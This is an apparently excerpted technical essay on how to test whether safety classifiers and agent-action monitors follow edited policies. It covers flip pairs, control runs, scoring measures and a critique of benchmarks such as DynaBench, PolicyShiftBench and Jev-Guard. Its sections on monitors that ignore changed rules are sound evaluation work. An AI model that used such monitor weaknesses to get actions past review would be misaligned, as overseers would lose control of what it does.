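Deleting a rule also leaves the policy silent on what the rule covered, which isn't the same as permitting it. Li and colleagues treat an item as safe once the policy no longer contains the rule it broke. This is correct if the policy allows everything it doesn't prohibit, but many policies don't say so. A moderator who found no rule on heroin in a forum's policy might well assume that someone forgot to write one. A classifier that keeps flagging heroin after the deletion may likewise be treating the missing rule as an oversight.

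It's useful to test both deleting the ban and explicitly permitting the content on the same posts. If a classifier keeps flagging an offer after the staff delete the ban but passes it once the policy permits it, its prior applies only where the policy doesn't address the content, and an operator can fix that by adding a sentence. If it flags the offer in both cases, the prior seems to be overriding the text.

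A policy's default can matter even when nobody has deleted anything. The forum's permission covers licensed shops, but a post might not mention whether the seller has a license. The policy has to specify whether the classifier should presume a license or require evidence of one. Some policies reverse the usual default. Song and colleagues wrote a policy for an identity-checking service thatprohibits every image that does not show an identity document or a bank card, so a photograph of a mountain violates it.

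Both versions of the policy should therefore state the default in the same words, unless the tester wants to change it. The strict and lenient policies that Weng and colleagues used don't meet this condition, because the strict policy's default is to answer "unsafe" when in doubt and the lenient policy's is to lean toward "safe". The thresholds in the individual rules also differ, so a changed verdict could come from the default or from the thresholds.

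Ambiguous content causes a different problem, because a classifier may change its verdict on a post simply because the post is borderline. Weng and colleagues took many of their cases from a dataset in which humans had labeled every case twice, once under a strict standard and once under a lenient one. They called a case clear if the labels matched and ambiguous if they didn't. Only about 10% of the dataset was ambiguous, so they oversampled those cases to study them separately. The models being tested had no influence on which cases counted as ambiguous. Dropping the posts on which the classifier seemed unsure would have hidden the failures the test was meant to detect.

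Keeping only clear posts makes the results easier to interpret but also makes the test easier. Real forums also contain posts that people would classify differently, and a classifier will probably do worse on them.

An edit that changes a rule usually also changes the policy's length or layout. After staff add a prohibition, a classifier might flag more posts only because the policy is longer and looks more official.

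### Three controls

An edit that adds text but changes no rule controls for length and layout. Weng and colleagues added a version number, a review date and a log line to their policy. Between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. Across the four models, 35 verdicts changed from safe to unsafe and 8 from unsafe to safe, so the extra text seems to have made the models stricter.

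These percentages include changes that would have happened without the extra text. The model with 10.5% also gave different answers in 6.8% of comparisons between identical runs (on a larger set of cases), so the extra text may explain only a few points of its total. For the forum, a good irrelevant edit would be a new sentence about profile picture size, the same length as the sentence that changes the cannabis rule.

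Running the same prompt several times shows how often verdicts change even when the prompt doesn't. Language models can give different answers to identical input even at temperature zero, which is supposed to make the model choose its most likely output every time. Weng and colleagues ran each prompt three times at this setting and compared the runs in pairs. Disagreement ranged from 0.7% to 6.8% across five models. Without this control, a tester would wrongly attribute this variation to the rewording.

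The remaining control is to run the classifier with no policy at all. If it flags a cannabis offer without a policy and also flags it under a policy that permits it, a training prior is a likely explanation. But passing the offer without a policy doesn't show that the classifier has no prior. When Li and colleagues removed the entire policy, the three models they tested mostly answered "safe", and F1 fell below 6%. That answer is literally correct, since nothing can violate an empty policy. A prior against drug sales might appear only when the prompt contains some rules to check against.

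### Scoring the verdicts

Each flip pair has four possible outcomes. The classifier can be right both times (R), flag the item both times (F), pass it both times (P), or get both verdicts backwards (B), passing the item when the policy prohibits it and flagging it when the policy permits it. Three of the four measures below use counts of these outcomes, and the fourth needs a separate rewording test.

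| Measure | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pair score | R ÷ (R + F + P + B) | Share of pairs with both verdicts right |
| Persistence rate | F ÷ (R + F) | Of the items flagged under the prohibiting policy, the share still flagged under the permitting one |
| Directional share of flips | R ÷ (R + B) | Of the verdicts that changed, the share that changed in the right direction |
| Excess flips | Share of verdicts changed by a rewrite − share changed between identical runs | Changes caused by wording alone |

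The pair score comes from Song and colleagues' image benchmark, and the directional share and excess flips come from Weng and colleagues' tests.

Suppose a tester runs three classifiers on 100 flip pairs, so each classifier gives 200 verdicts. The correct verdict is "violation" for half of them and "no violation" for the rest. The first classifier flags everything. The second is right on both sides of 60 pairs, flags both sides of 30 and passes both sides of 10. The third chooses each verdict at random with equal odds, so the table gives its average results.

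| | Flags everything | Follows the policy in part | Tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, F, P, B | 0, 100, 0, 0 | 60, 30, 10, 0 | 25, 25, 25, 25 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| F1 | 67% | 82% | 50% |
| Pair score | 0% | 60% | 25% |
| Persistence rate | 100% | 33% | 50% |
| Directional share | No flips | 100% | 50% |

In the middle column, the classifier correctly flags 60 + 30 = 90 items under the prohibiting policy and misses 10. Under the permitting policy, it correctly passes 60 + 10 = 70 and wrongly flags 30. That makes 160 right verdicts out of 200, or 80%. Precision is 90 ÷ 120, or 75%, and recall is 90%, which gives an F1 of 82%. The persistence rate is 30 ÷ 90 because it excludes the 10 items the classifier never flagged, which had no flag that could persist after the edit.

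The classifier that flags everything scores only 15 points lower on F1 than the one that follows the policy in most pairs, but 60 points lower on the pair score.

On a test made up entirely of flip pairs, the pair score equals twice the accuracy, minus one, plus the share of pairs that the classifier got backwards. If no pair is backwards, the pair score is accuracy rescaled so that a classifier that ignores the policy scores zero. An accuracy of 80% then becomes a pair score of 60%, and an accuracy of 50% becomes zero.

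The coin has a pair score of 25%, higher than the classifier that flags everything, although nobody would prefer to use the coin. A pair score near zero means the verdicts rarely move in the right direction, while a score near 25% could come from random answers. The directional share helps distinguish random answers from partial policy-following, since it's 50% for the coin and 100% for the classifier in the middle column. On its own, though, it would also be 100% for a classifier that changed only one verdict out of 100, as long as that change was in the right direction.

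The persistence rate applies to edits that relax a policy. For an edit that tightens one, the tester can calculate the share of passed items that the classifier still passes after the edit prohibits them. If the 100 pairs were tested in that direction, the classifier in the middle column would have passed 70 items at first and kept passing 10 of them, or 14%. It keeps flagging items that the policy now allows more often (33%) than it keeps passing items that the policy now prohibits (14%), which is what a prior against drug sales would produce.

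Published figures may use different denominators. Li and colleagues report the share of all violating items whose verdict correctly changes to "safe" after they delete the relevant rule. In the example, that is 60 of the 100 items, or 60%. Subtracting the persistence rate from 100% gives 67% instead, because the persistence rate excludes items the classifier missed at the start.

When an item appears under more than two policies, the tester must choose how to combine the pairs. If one policy blocks an image and three allow it, there are three flip pairs, and a mistake under the blocking policy causes all three to fail. Song and colleagues average the pair scores for each image and subject, then average across those groups, so that an image with many policies counts no more than an image with two.

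Excess flips are the verdict changes beyond those that occur between identical runs. If a rewrite changes 9 verdicts in 100 and two identical runs differ on 6, the excess is 3 percentage points. Both numbers must come from the same kind of comparison. For example, if a classifier flags an item in 90% of runs, two single runs will disagree about it 18% of the time, but a single run will disagree with the majority verdict of three other runs only about 12% of the time. A tester who compared the rewrite with a majority verdict and then subtracted the disagreement between single runs would get −6 points for a rewrite that had no effect, and could miss a real effect of that size.

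### How many pairs are enough

With n independent pairs and a pair score of p, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) on either side of p. For the classifier that scored 60% on 100 pairs, that is just under 10 points, so its true score probably lies between 50% and 70%. That interval is narrow enough to show that the classifier doesn't ignore the policy, but too wide to rank it against another classifier that scored 65%.

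The interval is widest when the true score is 50%. In that case, a margin of 10 points requires about 100 pairs, 5 points about 385, and 3 points almost 1,070. A reasonable plan is about 400 pairs for the overall score, with at least 100 for each kind of edit the tester wants to report separately. Reporting all six kinds in the table would require 600 items, although the rewording items would count toward excess flips instead of the pair score.

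The persistence rate is calculated only from items the classifier flagged under the original policy, so its margin of error is larger than it would be if every pair counted. In the example, 90 items were flagged, which gives a margin of about 10 points. With only 20 flagged items, the margin would be about 20 points. The tester should therefore start with posts the classifier is likely to flag, or collect more pairs.

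Excess flips are usually small, so the number of test items needed to detect them has to be calculated differently. Weng and colleagues estimate that, if identical runs disagree 5% of the time, a test needs about 185 items for an 80% chance of detecting an excess of 5 percentage points, and 477 items for an excess of 3 points.

To compare two classifiers, the tester should run both on the same pairs and look at the pairs where only one of them was right. Suppose one classifier scores 70% and the other 60%, each on 100 pairs. If they judged separate sets of pairs, the margin of error on the 10-point difference would be about 13 points, so the difference could easily be chance. If they judged the same pairs, and only the better one was right on 18 of them and only the other on 8, the margin would be just under 10 points, and the difference would be just barely statistically significant.

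Rerunning a test on the same pairs is no substitute for collecting more pairs. Song and colleagues repeated their evaluation of most models, and the standard deviation of the pair score across runs never exceeded 2.6 points. They warn against treating these figures as confidence intervals. A model can give the same verdicts every time and still score higher than it would on a different set of images.

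All of these numbers are valid only if the pairs are independent, and they often aren't. If a tester makes 400 pairs from 40 posts, one strange post affects ten of them. Weng and colleagues handle this by resampling whole items when they calculate their intervals, which keeps all the results for one item together. Policies can cause the same problem. If all 400 pairs use the sentence that permits licensed shops to sell cannabis, the test measures the classifier's response to that sentence precisely but gives very little evidence of how the classifier would respond to a new age limit.

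## Removing or changing a single rule

Deleting a rule is a simple way to test whether a classifier relies on it. Li, Zhao and Xiao tried this in May 2026 on DynaGuard, a classifier that researchers at the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One built to enforce rules written by its users. DynaGuard had done well on rules that weren't in its training data, but most of its "violation" verdicts seem to have stayed the same after the rule that justified them was deleted.

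### DynaGuard and its unseen rules

Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) built DynaGuard, a classifier for rules that no safety taxonomy contains, such as "Do not give discounts." They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used three language models to expand the list to 5,000, and removed the ambiguous ones. They combined and paraphrased the rules to make 40,000 policies. For each policy, a language model wrote a conversation in which a company's chatbot either follows the rules or breaks one. DynaGuard has to judge the whole list of rules at once, but GPT-4o labeled the conversations one rule at a time because general models do this better than they judge a long list.

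The resulting dataset, DynaBench, has a test set of 543 conversations that people planned by hand. None of the test rules appear in the training data. The test policies are longer, with a median of 10 rules and a maximum of 91.

DynaGuard-8B, the largest version, reached an F1 of 73.1% on this test. GPT-4o-mini reached 70.1%, and Qwen3-8B, the general model that Hoover and colleagues fine-tuned to make DynaGuard-8B, reached 60.7%. Llama Guard 3 reached 13.1%. The researchers had kept its 14 standard categories and added the whole policy as a fifteenth, which is very different from how Meta trained it.

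The best evidence that DynaGuard generalizes is a comparison of training data. The smaller Qwen3-4B scored 26.7% on DynaBench before fine-tuning. Training on ordinary safety datasets raised that to 33.3%, while training on DynaBench raised it to 75.4%, even though the test rules were new. Training on DynaBench alone also raised F1 on WildGuard, a conventional safety benchmark, from 41.0% to 68.0%.

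Hoover and colleagues also had DynaGuard check another model's responses to IFEval, a set of tasks with instructions about things like formatting. The other model had failed to follow the instructions on 232 of the 541 tasks. DynaGuard caught 157 of these failures and wrongly flagged 43 of the 309 successes.

Performance varied a lot by type of rule. DynaGuard-8B was wrong on 1.4% of the items about industry-specific policies, 53.4% of those that required counting, and 60.7% of those with multi-clause rules. The cannabis forum's permission is a multi-clause rule because it depends on the seller's license, testing and the buyer's age. Brachfeld's university news article *UMD and Capital One Team Reinvent AI Guardrails* quotes Hoover as saying that there is "still brittleness" in getting such models to apply custom policies reliably.

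F1 on unseen rules also doesn't show how the classifier reached its verdicts. It may have identified the broken rule, or it may have learned what conversations tend to look like when a chatbot breaks one. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found that the second explanation is possible. On DynaBench conversations, a simple model that counts words and never sees the policy scored 0.982, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every violating conversation ranks above every compliant one. Because the model has to learn from labeled examples first, its score shows that the data contain cues to violations, but not that DynaGuard uses them.

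### Deleting the broken rule

Li and colleagues ran their deletion probe, which removes only the rules an item breaks, on DynaGuard-8B, Qwen3-4B, and a version of Qwen3-4B that writes out its reasoning first. In a separate probe, they only shuffled the rules, which should not change any verdicts.

| Model | Flip to "safe" after deletion | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Same verdict in every order |
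|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 82% | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

The specialized classifier did worst on deletion, but we can't interpret the flip rates without knowing their denominators. Suppose a classifier judges 100 violating items and flags 20 of them. After the tester deletes the rules those items violate, the classifier still flags 15 of the 20 and nothing else. At least three figures could be called its flip rate.

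| Definition | Calculation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Changed verdicts, as a share of items flagged before | 5 ÷ 20 | 25% |
| Changed verdicts, as a share of all violating items | 5 ÷ 100 | 5% |
| "Safe" verdicts after deletion, as a share of all violating items | 85 ÷ 100 | 85% |

The persistence rate is 75%, so this classifier's flags mostly did not change when the rule was deleted. The share of "safe" verdicts, 85%, would make it look as if the classifier followed the edited policy, but 80 of those 85 verdicts were already "safe" before the deletion. A classifier that never flags anything would score 100% on that measure.

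Li and colleagues describe their figure as the fraction of samples "whose verdict correctly flips to safe" within the unsafe subset, but Qwen3-4B's other scores show that it can't be a share of all violating items. The F1 scores reported with the probe match those for an altered version of DynaBench elsewhere in the paper. Qwen3-4B's accuracy of 63.1% and F1 of 26.9% on that set imply that it correctly flagged about 7 items in every 100. The same calculation for DynaGuard-4B gives 23, so at least 23 items in every 100 were violations. Qwen3-4B caught at most 30% of these, so it can't have changed its verdict to safe on 64% of them.

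The last definition in the table doesn't fit either. If 64% of the violating items were "safe" after the rules they broke were deleted, Qwen3-4B would still have flagged 36%, more than it flagged with those rules present. The remaining reading is that the figure is the share of previously flagged items whose verdict changed. If so, the persistence rate was about 36% for Qwen3-4B, 18% for its thinking version, and 64% for DynaGuard-8B.

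On this reading, Qwen3-4B's low initial flag rate leaves few items to measure but doesn't inflate its score. If the altered set has 543 items, as the original does, Qwen3-4B's rate is based on about 37, with a margin of error of about 15 points, and DynaGuard-8B's on about 100, with a margin of about 9. The 28-point gap between the models is too large to be chance. But each model was tested on the items it had flagged itself, and DynaGuard's larger set probably includes harder ones. Comparing the models on items that both had flagged would be fairer.

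Li and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning "eroded" DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. Their probe doesn't establish this, because they compared DynaGuard-8B with Qwen3-4B rather than Qwen3-8B, the model it was fine-tuned from. Comparing DynaGuard-8B with Qwen3-8B, or DynaGuard-4B with Qwen3-4B, would have isolated the effect of fine-tuning.

The paper also promotes a rival classifier, LPG, but its published deletion probe doesn't include it. On the altered DynaBench, which removes the violated rules from 30% of the unsafe items, LPG's accuracy was 72.2% and DynaGuard-8B's was 71.8%. The gap would likely be much larger if LPG had solved the problem.

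### What happens with no policy at all

Without any policy, these three models mostly answered "safe", and their F1 scores fell below 6%, from 26.9% for Qwen3-4B, 55.1% for its thinking version and 56.6% for DynaGuard-8B. Unless precision also fell sharply, recall without a policy must have been around 3%.

This makes DynaGuard's failure more puzzling. A classifier that judged content purely by its training would flag the same conversations with or without a policy. DynaGuard lost almost all its flags when the whole policy was removed, but kept about 64% of them when only the rules the conversation broke were removed. One explanation is that it needs some policy to flag anything, but then answers "violation" when the chatbot seems to misbehave, without checking carefully which rule applies.

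There are also more mundane explanations. An empty policy is an unusual input, and these models may simply output "safe" when a prompt looks incomplete. Some conversations may also break a remaining rule in a way the labels missed. And DynaGuard may never have learned that removing a rule can change the correct label. Hoover and colleagues describe no training examples in which the conversation stays the same but removing a rule reverses the label. Meta created such examples for Llama Guard by dropping categories.

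Sadhu and colleagues repeated the deletion probe on LPG. Of 182 items that LPG had flagged, 44.5% became "safe" after they deleted the violated rule, so the persistence rate was 55.5%. When they then replaced the rule with one that permitted the conduct, only 7.1% of the verdicts changed.

Explicit permissions changed fewer verdicts than gaps in the policy did, even though a permission should be harder to misread. LPG usually found the relevant clause, citing its position correctly 91% to 95% of the time. Its verdicts seem to have depended on whether the policy had a clause on the subject, and not on whether that clause prohibited or allowed the conduct. If the cannabis forum used a classifier like this, replacing "Members may not offer cannabis for sale" with "Licensed shops may offer cannabis for sale" could work less well than deleting the sentence.

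Sadhu and colleagues call the general failure "rule blindness". The term is too strong for the deletion result, since nearly half of the flags disappeared, but it fairly describes what happened with the permissive rule. They have their own detector, though they report that it fails their tests too.

### Shuffling the rules

The shuffling probe used a different benchmark, GuardSet-X. DynaGuard-8B lost 7.4 points of accuracy when the order of the rules changed, the largest drop of any model tested. A list of separate prohibitions means the same in any order, so some of the model's correct verdicts must have depended on a rule's position in the list.

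Accuracy alone doesn't show how often individual verdicts change. DynaGuard gave the same verdict in every order for 86.7% of items, compared with 79.6% for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B's accuracy dropped by less than 3 points because its newly correct and newly incorrect verdicts nearly canceled out. GuardReasoner-3B, a safety classifier that reasons before answering, was the least consistent at 65.7%, and its accuracy rose from 60.7% to 67.1%.

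The standard deviations of these consistency rates add no evidence beyond the averages. Li and colleagues take their large size, between 31 and 47 points, as a sign that verdicts flip arbitrarily. But each item either keeps its verdict or doesn't, so the standard deviation follows from the average. For an average of 79.6%, it is √(0.796 × 0.204), or about 40 points, which is what they report for Qwen3-4B.

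The shuffling results also cast some doubt on the flip rates from the deletion probe. If Qwen3-4B changes its verdict on a fifth of items when only the order of the rules changes, some of its flips after a deletion may have had nothing to do with which rule was deleted. The obvious control is to delete a rule that the item doesn't break and count how many verdicts change. Li and colleagues report no such control, so the 64% may overstate how well Qwen3-4B follows the policy.

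### Changing a number

Deleting a rule relaxes the policy. Operators also tighten rules, often by changing a single number, and an October 2026 test shows how that can go wrong.

*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reviews the actions of AI agents before they take effect. The classifier uses the same internal representation of the policy and the action to choose between "compliant" and "violation" and, separately, between "safe" and "unsafe".

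The researchers edited five kinds of rule without retraining the model. For each kind, they wrote six actions whose correct verdict changed with the edit and six controls whose correct verdict stayed the same. For example, one policy let agents send public announcements to company or partner addresses, and the edit limited them to company addresses. An announcement to a partner became a violation, while one to a colleague remained compliant.

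The compliance output was right under both versions for 21 of the 30 affected actions, a pair score of 70%. It got all six actions right for each of three kinds of rule (recipients, publication and storage region), three of six for security authorization, and none of six for data retention. It was right on all 30 controls. The safety output was right on all 30 affected actions but only 24 of the 30 controls.

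The retention rule accounts for all six of the safety output's errors and six of the compliance output's nine. The original policy let agents keep data for up to 90 days, and the edit cut the limit to 30. The table shows the verdicts, which were the same for all six examples in each row.

| Request and output | 90-day limit | 30-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep data for 90 days: correct verdict | Allowed | Prohibited |
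| Compliance output | Compliant | Compliant |
| Safety output | Safe | Unsafe |
| Keep data for 14 days: correct verdict | Allowed | Allowed |
| Compliance output | Compliant | Compliant |
| Safety output | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The compliance output ignored the new limit. The safety output appears to have followed it, but the 14-day requests make this doubtful. Under the original policy, it accepted data retention for 90 days but rejected it for 14, even though an upper limit that allows 90 days also allows 14. A classifier that only checked whether the number in the request also appeared in the policy would give the same four verdicts. Hu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They could have added an irrelevant sentence containing the number 14 to the original policy and checked whether the 14-day requests became "safe".

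If the test had included only the affected actions, the safety output would have had a perfect score. The controls revealed the problem, and they show why an operator has to test the specific output the system acts on. In Jev-Guard, a separate permission check, rather than either of these outputs, determines whether an action goes ahead. That check doesn't read the edited rule, so an operator who shortened the retention limit would change the warnings but not what the agent could do.

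These are small tests of one model. Hu and colleagues invented the cases themselves, and the six examples within each kind of rule behave so similarly that they are closer to one observation than six. When the researchers resampled whole kinds of rule, the 95% interval for the 70% pair score ran from 30% to 100%. The results show that these failures can happen but give little evidence of how often. They are more credible because Hu and colleagues were reporting faults in their own system.

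They also edited the list of categories that the classifier uses to describe an action. When they deleted a category and named a fallback for the actions in it, accuracy on 24 actions fell from 95.8% to 50.0%. Reversing the order of the categories without changing their meanings reduced accuracy to 75.0%.

Splitting a category reduced overall accuracy less, to 83.3%, but the split affected only four of the actions, and the classifier got all four wrong. One was an attempt to read a file called passwords_0.json, which the classifier had correctly labeled "Credential access". After the researchers divided that category into password files and API tokens, the classifier labeled the same action "Benign workspace action".

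## Judging the same content under strict and permissive policies

A broader test than editing one rule is to have a classifier judge the same item under complete policies, some strict and some permissive, and compare the verdicts. Song and colleagues published the largest test of this kind, PolicyShiftBench, in July 2026. Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2 were almost never right under both policies in a pair, with pair scores of 1.6% and 4.5%. PolicyShiftBench consists of images, and there seems to be no text benchmark with the same design.

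### Seven policies for every image

PolicyShiftBench has 2,000 prompts about 265 images, an average of 7.55 prompts per image. Each prompt contains one image and seven policies, one each for nudity, violence, drugs and other regulated goods, brands and copyright, culture and religion, privacy, and text inside the image. Song and colleagues wrote 28 policies, three to five for each subject, for settings such as a children's channel, a news archive and a lingerie shop. All but three of the images violate the policies in some prompts and comply in others.

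The labels come from the recorded facts and formulas described earlier. Three models answered 53 factual questions about each of 8,973 pictures and agreed unanimously on 97.5% of the answers. Most of the answers were probably an easy "no", which makes the agreement less impressive, and the other 2.5% still amounts to more than one disputed fact per picture on average. Because the models recorded only facts, their own safety judgments could not directly affect the labels. Reviewers who saw the finished labels accepted 95% of them.

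Each half of the benchmark has 1,000 prompts, of which 500 are violations. One half uses 16 policies that Song and colleagues also used to train their classifier, PolicyShiftGuard. The other half uses 12 held-out policies.

### One photograph under two policies

Suppose a photograph shows a man lighting a joint. The recorded facts are visible cannabis, substance use, and no hard drugs. Of the two held-out drug policies, the one for regions where cannabis is legal allows the photograph, and the online pharmacy's policy blocks it because it shows substance use. The two prompts form a flip pair as long as the other six policies allow the photograph in both prompts.

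| Classifier | Cannabis is legal | Online pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | No violation | Violation |
| Sees the joint and flags all drugs | Violation | Violation |
| Sees the joint but doesn't apply the pharmacy's rule | No violation | No violation |
| Doesn't notice the joint | No violation | No violation |

All three classifiers fail the pair. The last two give identical answers, so the pair score doesn't distinguish them, but one fails because it can't apply the rule and the other because it can't detect the detail that the rule is about.

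A third prompt, using a policy that bans cannabis, can help show whether the classifier detected the joint. If it flags the same photograph and names the drug policy as the one violated, it probably did, and its mistake under the pharmacy's policy is a failure to apply the rule. If it also passes the photograph under the ban, the tester can ask it directly whether anyone in the picture is smoking. Song and colleagues have the recorded facts for such a check, but they don't report how often each tested model detected the relevant details.

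### The scores

The table shows a selection of the models, with each score averaged over the two halves.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 19.6% | 1.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8% | 36.1% | 4.5% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 51.6% | 57.9% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 61.0% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6% | 20.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1% | 49.4% | 27.4% |
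| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 39.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 76.9% | 72.1% |

Llama Guard 4 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B have similar pair scores, but their F1 scores are 41 points apart, mostly because Qwen2.5-VL-3B flagged far more often. Llama Guard 4's accuracy and F1 imply that it flagged about 18% of the prompts in the first half and 5% in the held-out half, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B flagged about 97% and 60%. Neither model adjusted its verdicts to the policy, but Llama Guard 4 usually passed both sides of a pair and Qwen2.5-VL-3B usually flagged both.

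Llama Guard 4 mainly missed violations, so its result is not evidence of the persistent false alarms that would trouble the cannabis forum. Its 14 standard categories don't include tattoos or brand logos, and a policy that prohibited them seems to have made little difference.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did far better than the specialized classifiers from Meta and Google, though they still failed about half of the pairs. If each of the 265 images counts as one observation, the margin of error on their scores is about 6 points. That is too wide to rank the two models, but too small to account for their lead over the classifiers.

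Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the pair score rose from 4.8% at 7 billion parameters to 27.4% at 72 billion. Reasoning before the verdict raised another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from 18.6% to 29.8%, but increased the time per prompt from about 0.12 seconds to 13 seconds. The improvement suggests that some of the model's failures were in applying the rules, since the pictures were the same, although reasoning may also have helped it notice details.

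The test was harder on Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2 than on the general models. Google built ShieldGemma 2 to judge three fixed policies one at a time, but here it received seven at once. An operator who ran it separately for each policy might get better verdicts. The scores show that these classifiers can't do this kind of task without changes, but not how much of the failure came from the unfamiliar format and how much from a training prior.

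### When 92% accuracy means little

Song and colleagues also report accuracy by subject. Llama Guard 4 was right 92.0% of the time on the held-out drug policies and 4.7% of the time on the held-out privacy policy. This difference may not mean that Llama Guard 4 understands drug rules well and privacy rules badly.

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, flagged only about 15 of the 1,000 held-out prompts. It scored 94.7% on the drug policies and 1.3% on the privacy policy because it almost always answered "no violation", which was apparently the correct verdict for about 95% of the drug prompts and almost none of the privacy prompts.

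The privacy policy comes from the identity-checking service and allows only images of identity documents and bank cards. It is unusually good for distinguishing a failure to recognize what an image shows from a failure to apply the rule. A classifier doesn't need to find a small or blurred detail to recognize that a picture of a meal is not a passport, so if it allows the picture, it most likely didn't apply the rule.

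Gemini 3 Flash was right on 92.0% of these prompts, so the policy is clear enough for a model to follow. GPT-5.4 was right on 51.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17.3%.

### A trained verdict that survives

PolicyShiftGuard-7B did well on the benchmark as a whole, but its accuracy on privacy prompts was 90.6% under the policies from its training and only 15.3% under the held-out policy. All four privacy policies in training block identity documents, while the held-out policy requires them. The model seems to have kept the verdicts it learned in training when the new policy reversed them.

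This failure probably had no effect on PolicyShiftGuard-7B's pair score. The held-out half has only one policy each for privacy, nudity and text inside images, so it has no pairs of policies on the same one of these subjects that disagree about an image. The model's pair score of 70.4% on that half therefore seems to come from the other four subjects.

The drug policies show a milder version of the same problem, with the classifier flagging permitted content, which is the error that matters to the cannabis forum. All four drug policies in PolicyShiftGuard's training data block cannabis, and both held-out ones allow it (the pharmacy's policy allows products but not smoking). PolicyShiftGuard-7B got 72.6% of the held-out drug prompts right. Passing every image would have scored about 95%, so the model must have wrongly flagged more than a fifth of the permitted ones. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash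 got 92.9% and 91.2% right.

A training prior against cannabis would explain those false alarms, but the published figures don't show which images the model flagged. Some may have contained tobacco or alcohol, and the model may have flagged others under one of the six policies on other subjects.

The researchers who built the benchmark also built its best-scoring model. They have released the code and data so that others can check the score. But they wrote both the training and held-out policies, using the same layout and list of facts, and some are nearly identical. For example, a training policy for an anti-addiction site blocks hard drugs, cannabis and acts of consumption, and the held-out pharmacy policy differs only in allowing cannabis products. An operator's own policy would probably resemble the training policies less.

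PolicyShiftGuard-7B's score of 72.1% also leaves limited room for improvement. Song and colleagues don't report a human pair score, but blind human accuracy of 88% to 90% suggests one of around 80%. Quite a few of the model's errors may therefore be on disputed cases, but such cases can't account for scores of 2% or 5%.

### LlavaGuard and the first changeable image policies

In *LlavaGuard* (2024), Helff, Friedrich and colleagues described an image classifier that takes a policy in its prompt. The policy has nine categories, each listing what an image should not show and what it can. The researchers wanted operators to be able to change the policy because, for example, cannabis is illegal in some countries but not in others.

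Helff and colleagues trained LlavaGuard on 2,952 human-labeled images and tested it on 345 others. The larger version reached a balanced accuracy of 86.1%, which is the average of its accuracy on violating and on acceptable images. But they used the same policy throughout the test, so the result doesn't show that a different policy would have changed the verdicts.

Later versions added some variation. Song and colleagues say the LlavaGuard data includes some images that appear under more than one policy, but no measure of whether a model follows the change in policy. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, LlavaGuard's operators can exempt a category or adjust its rules, but can't add a new category.

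### SafeEditBench: changing the picture as well as the policy

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (March 2026) builds its benchmark, SafeEditBench, from images in LlavaGuard's test set. An image-editing model made a safe copy of each unsafe picture by changing only the offending part, such as replacing a weapon with a camera. People then labeled the images under five policies, written by Google's Gemini, that range from very permissive (L1) to very strict (L5). None of the images violates L1, while 59% violate L5, which prohibits even a picture of a kiss.

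With this design, the researchers could test whether a classifier notices the offending detail by comparing its judgments of a picture and its edited copy under one policy. They could separately test whether it applies the right rule by comparing its judgments of the same picture under several policies. However, they scored each policy separately and report neither comparison.

The table gives accuracy for L1, where there are no violations, and F1 for the rest. The researchers trained SafeGuard-VL, their own classifier, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

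| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 100% | 0% | 0% | 42.4% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 44.9% | 5.6% | 14.1% | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49.2% | 16.7% | 31.8% | 66.1% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.5% | 20.6% | 37.4% | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| SafeGuard-VL, original images | 44.1% | 20.3% | 35.2% | 70.4% | 64.7% |
| SafeGuard-VL, edited images | 54.2% | 23.1% | 35.9% | 72.6% | 66.2% |

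Llama Guard caught no violations under L2, L3 or L5, so it was probably passing nearly everything. Its perfect score under L1 is therefore not a sign that it followed the permissive policy.

The other models wrongly flagged about half of the images under L1. A training prior could cause this, but so could errors in applying the policy. L1 permits offensive and shocking speech but still prohibits targeted harassment, incitement and malicious impersonation, and a model that flagged a disturbing picture may have misapplied one of those rules.

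*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* attributes the results to a conflict between the models' safety priors and unusual policies, saying that models do well under the conventional policies (L3 and L4) and badly under the extreme ones (L1 and L5). The table doesn't really fit this explanation, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 37.4% under L3 and 70.3% under L5. F1 tends to rise with the share of violations, and a program that flagged every image would score about 74% under L5, higher than any model in the table.

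### What training on one policy did

The researchers also trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a single policy each and tested them on all five. The copy fine-tuned on L1 labeled examples scored 100% under L1 and 0% under every other policy. It had stopped using the policy because every L1 example was labeled "safe", so it only had to learn to answer "safe" every time. This shows that fine-tuning can destroy a model's ability to follow policies, though a developer would have no good reason to train a classifier on examples that all have the same label.

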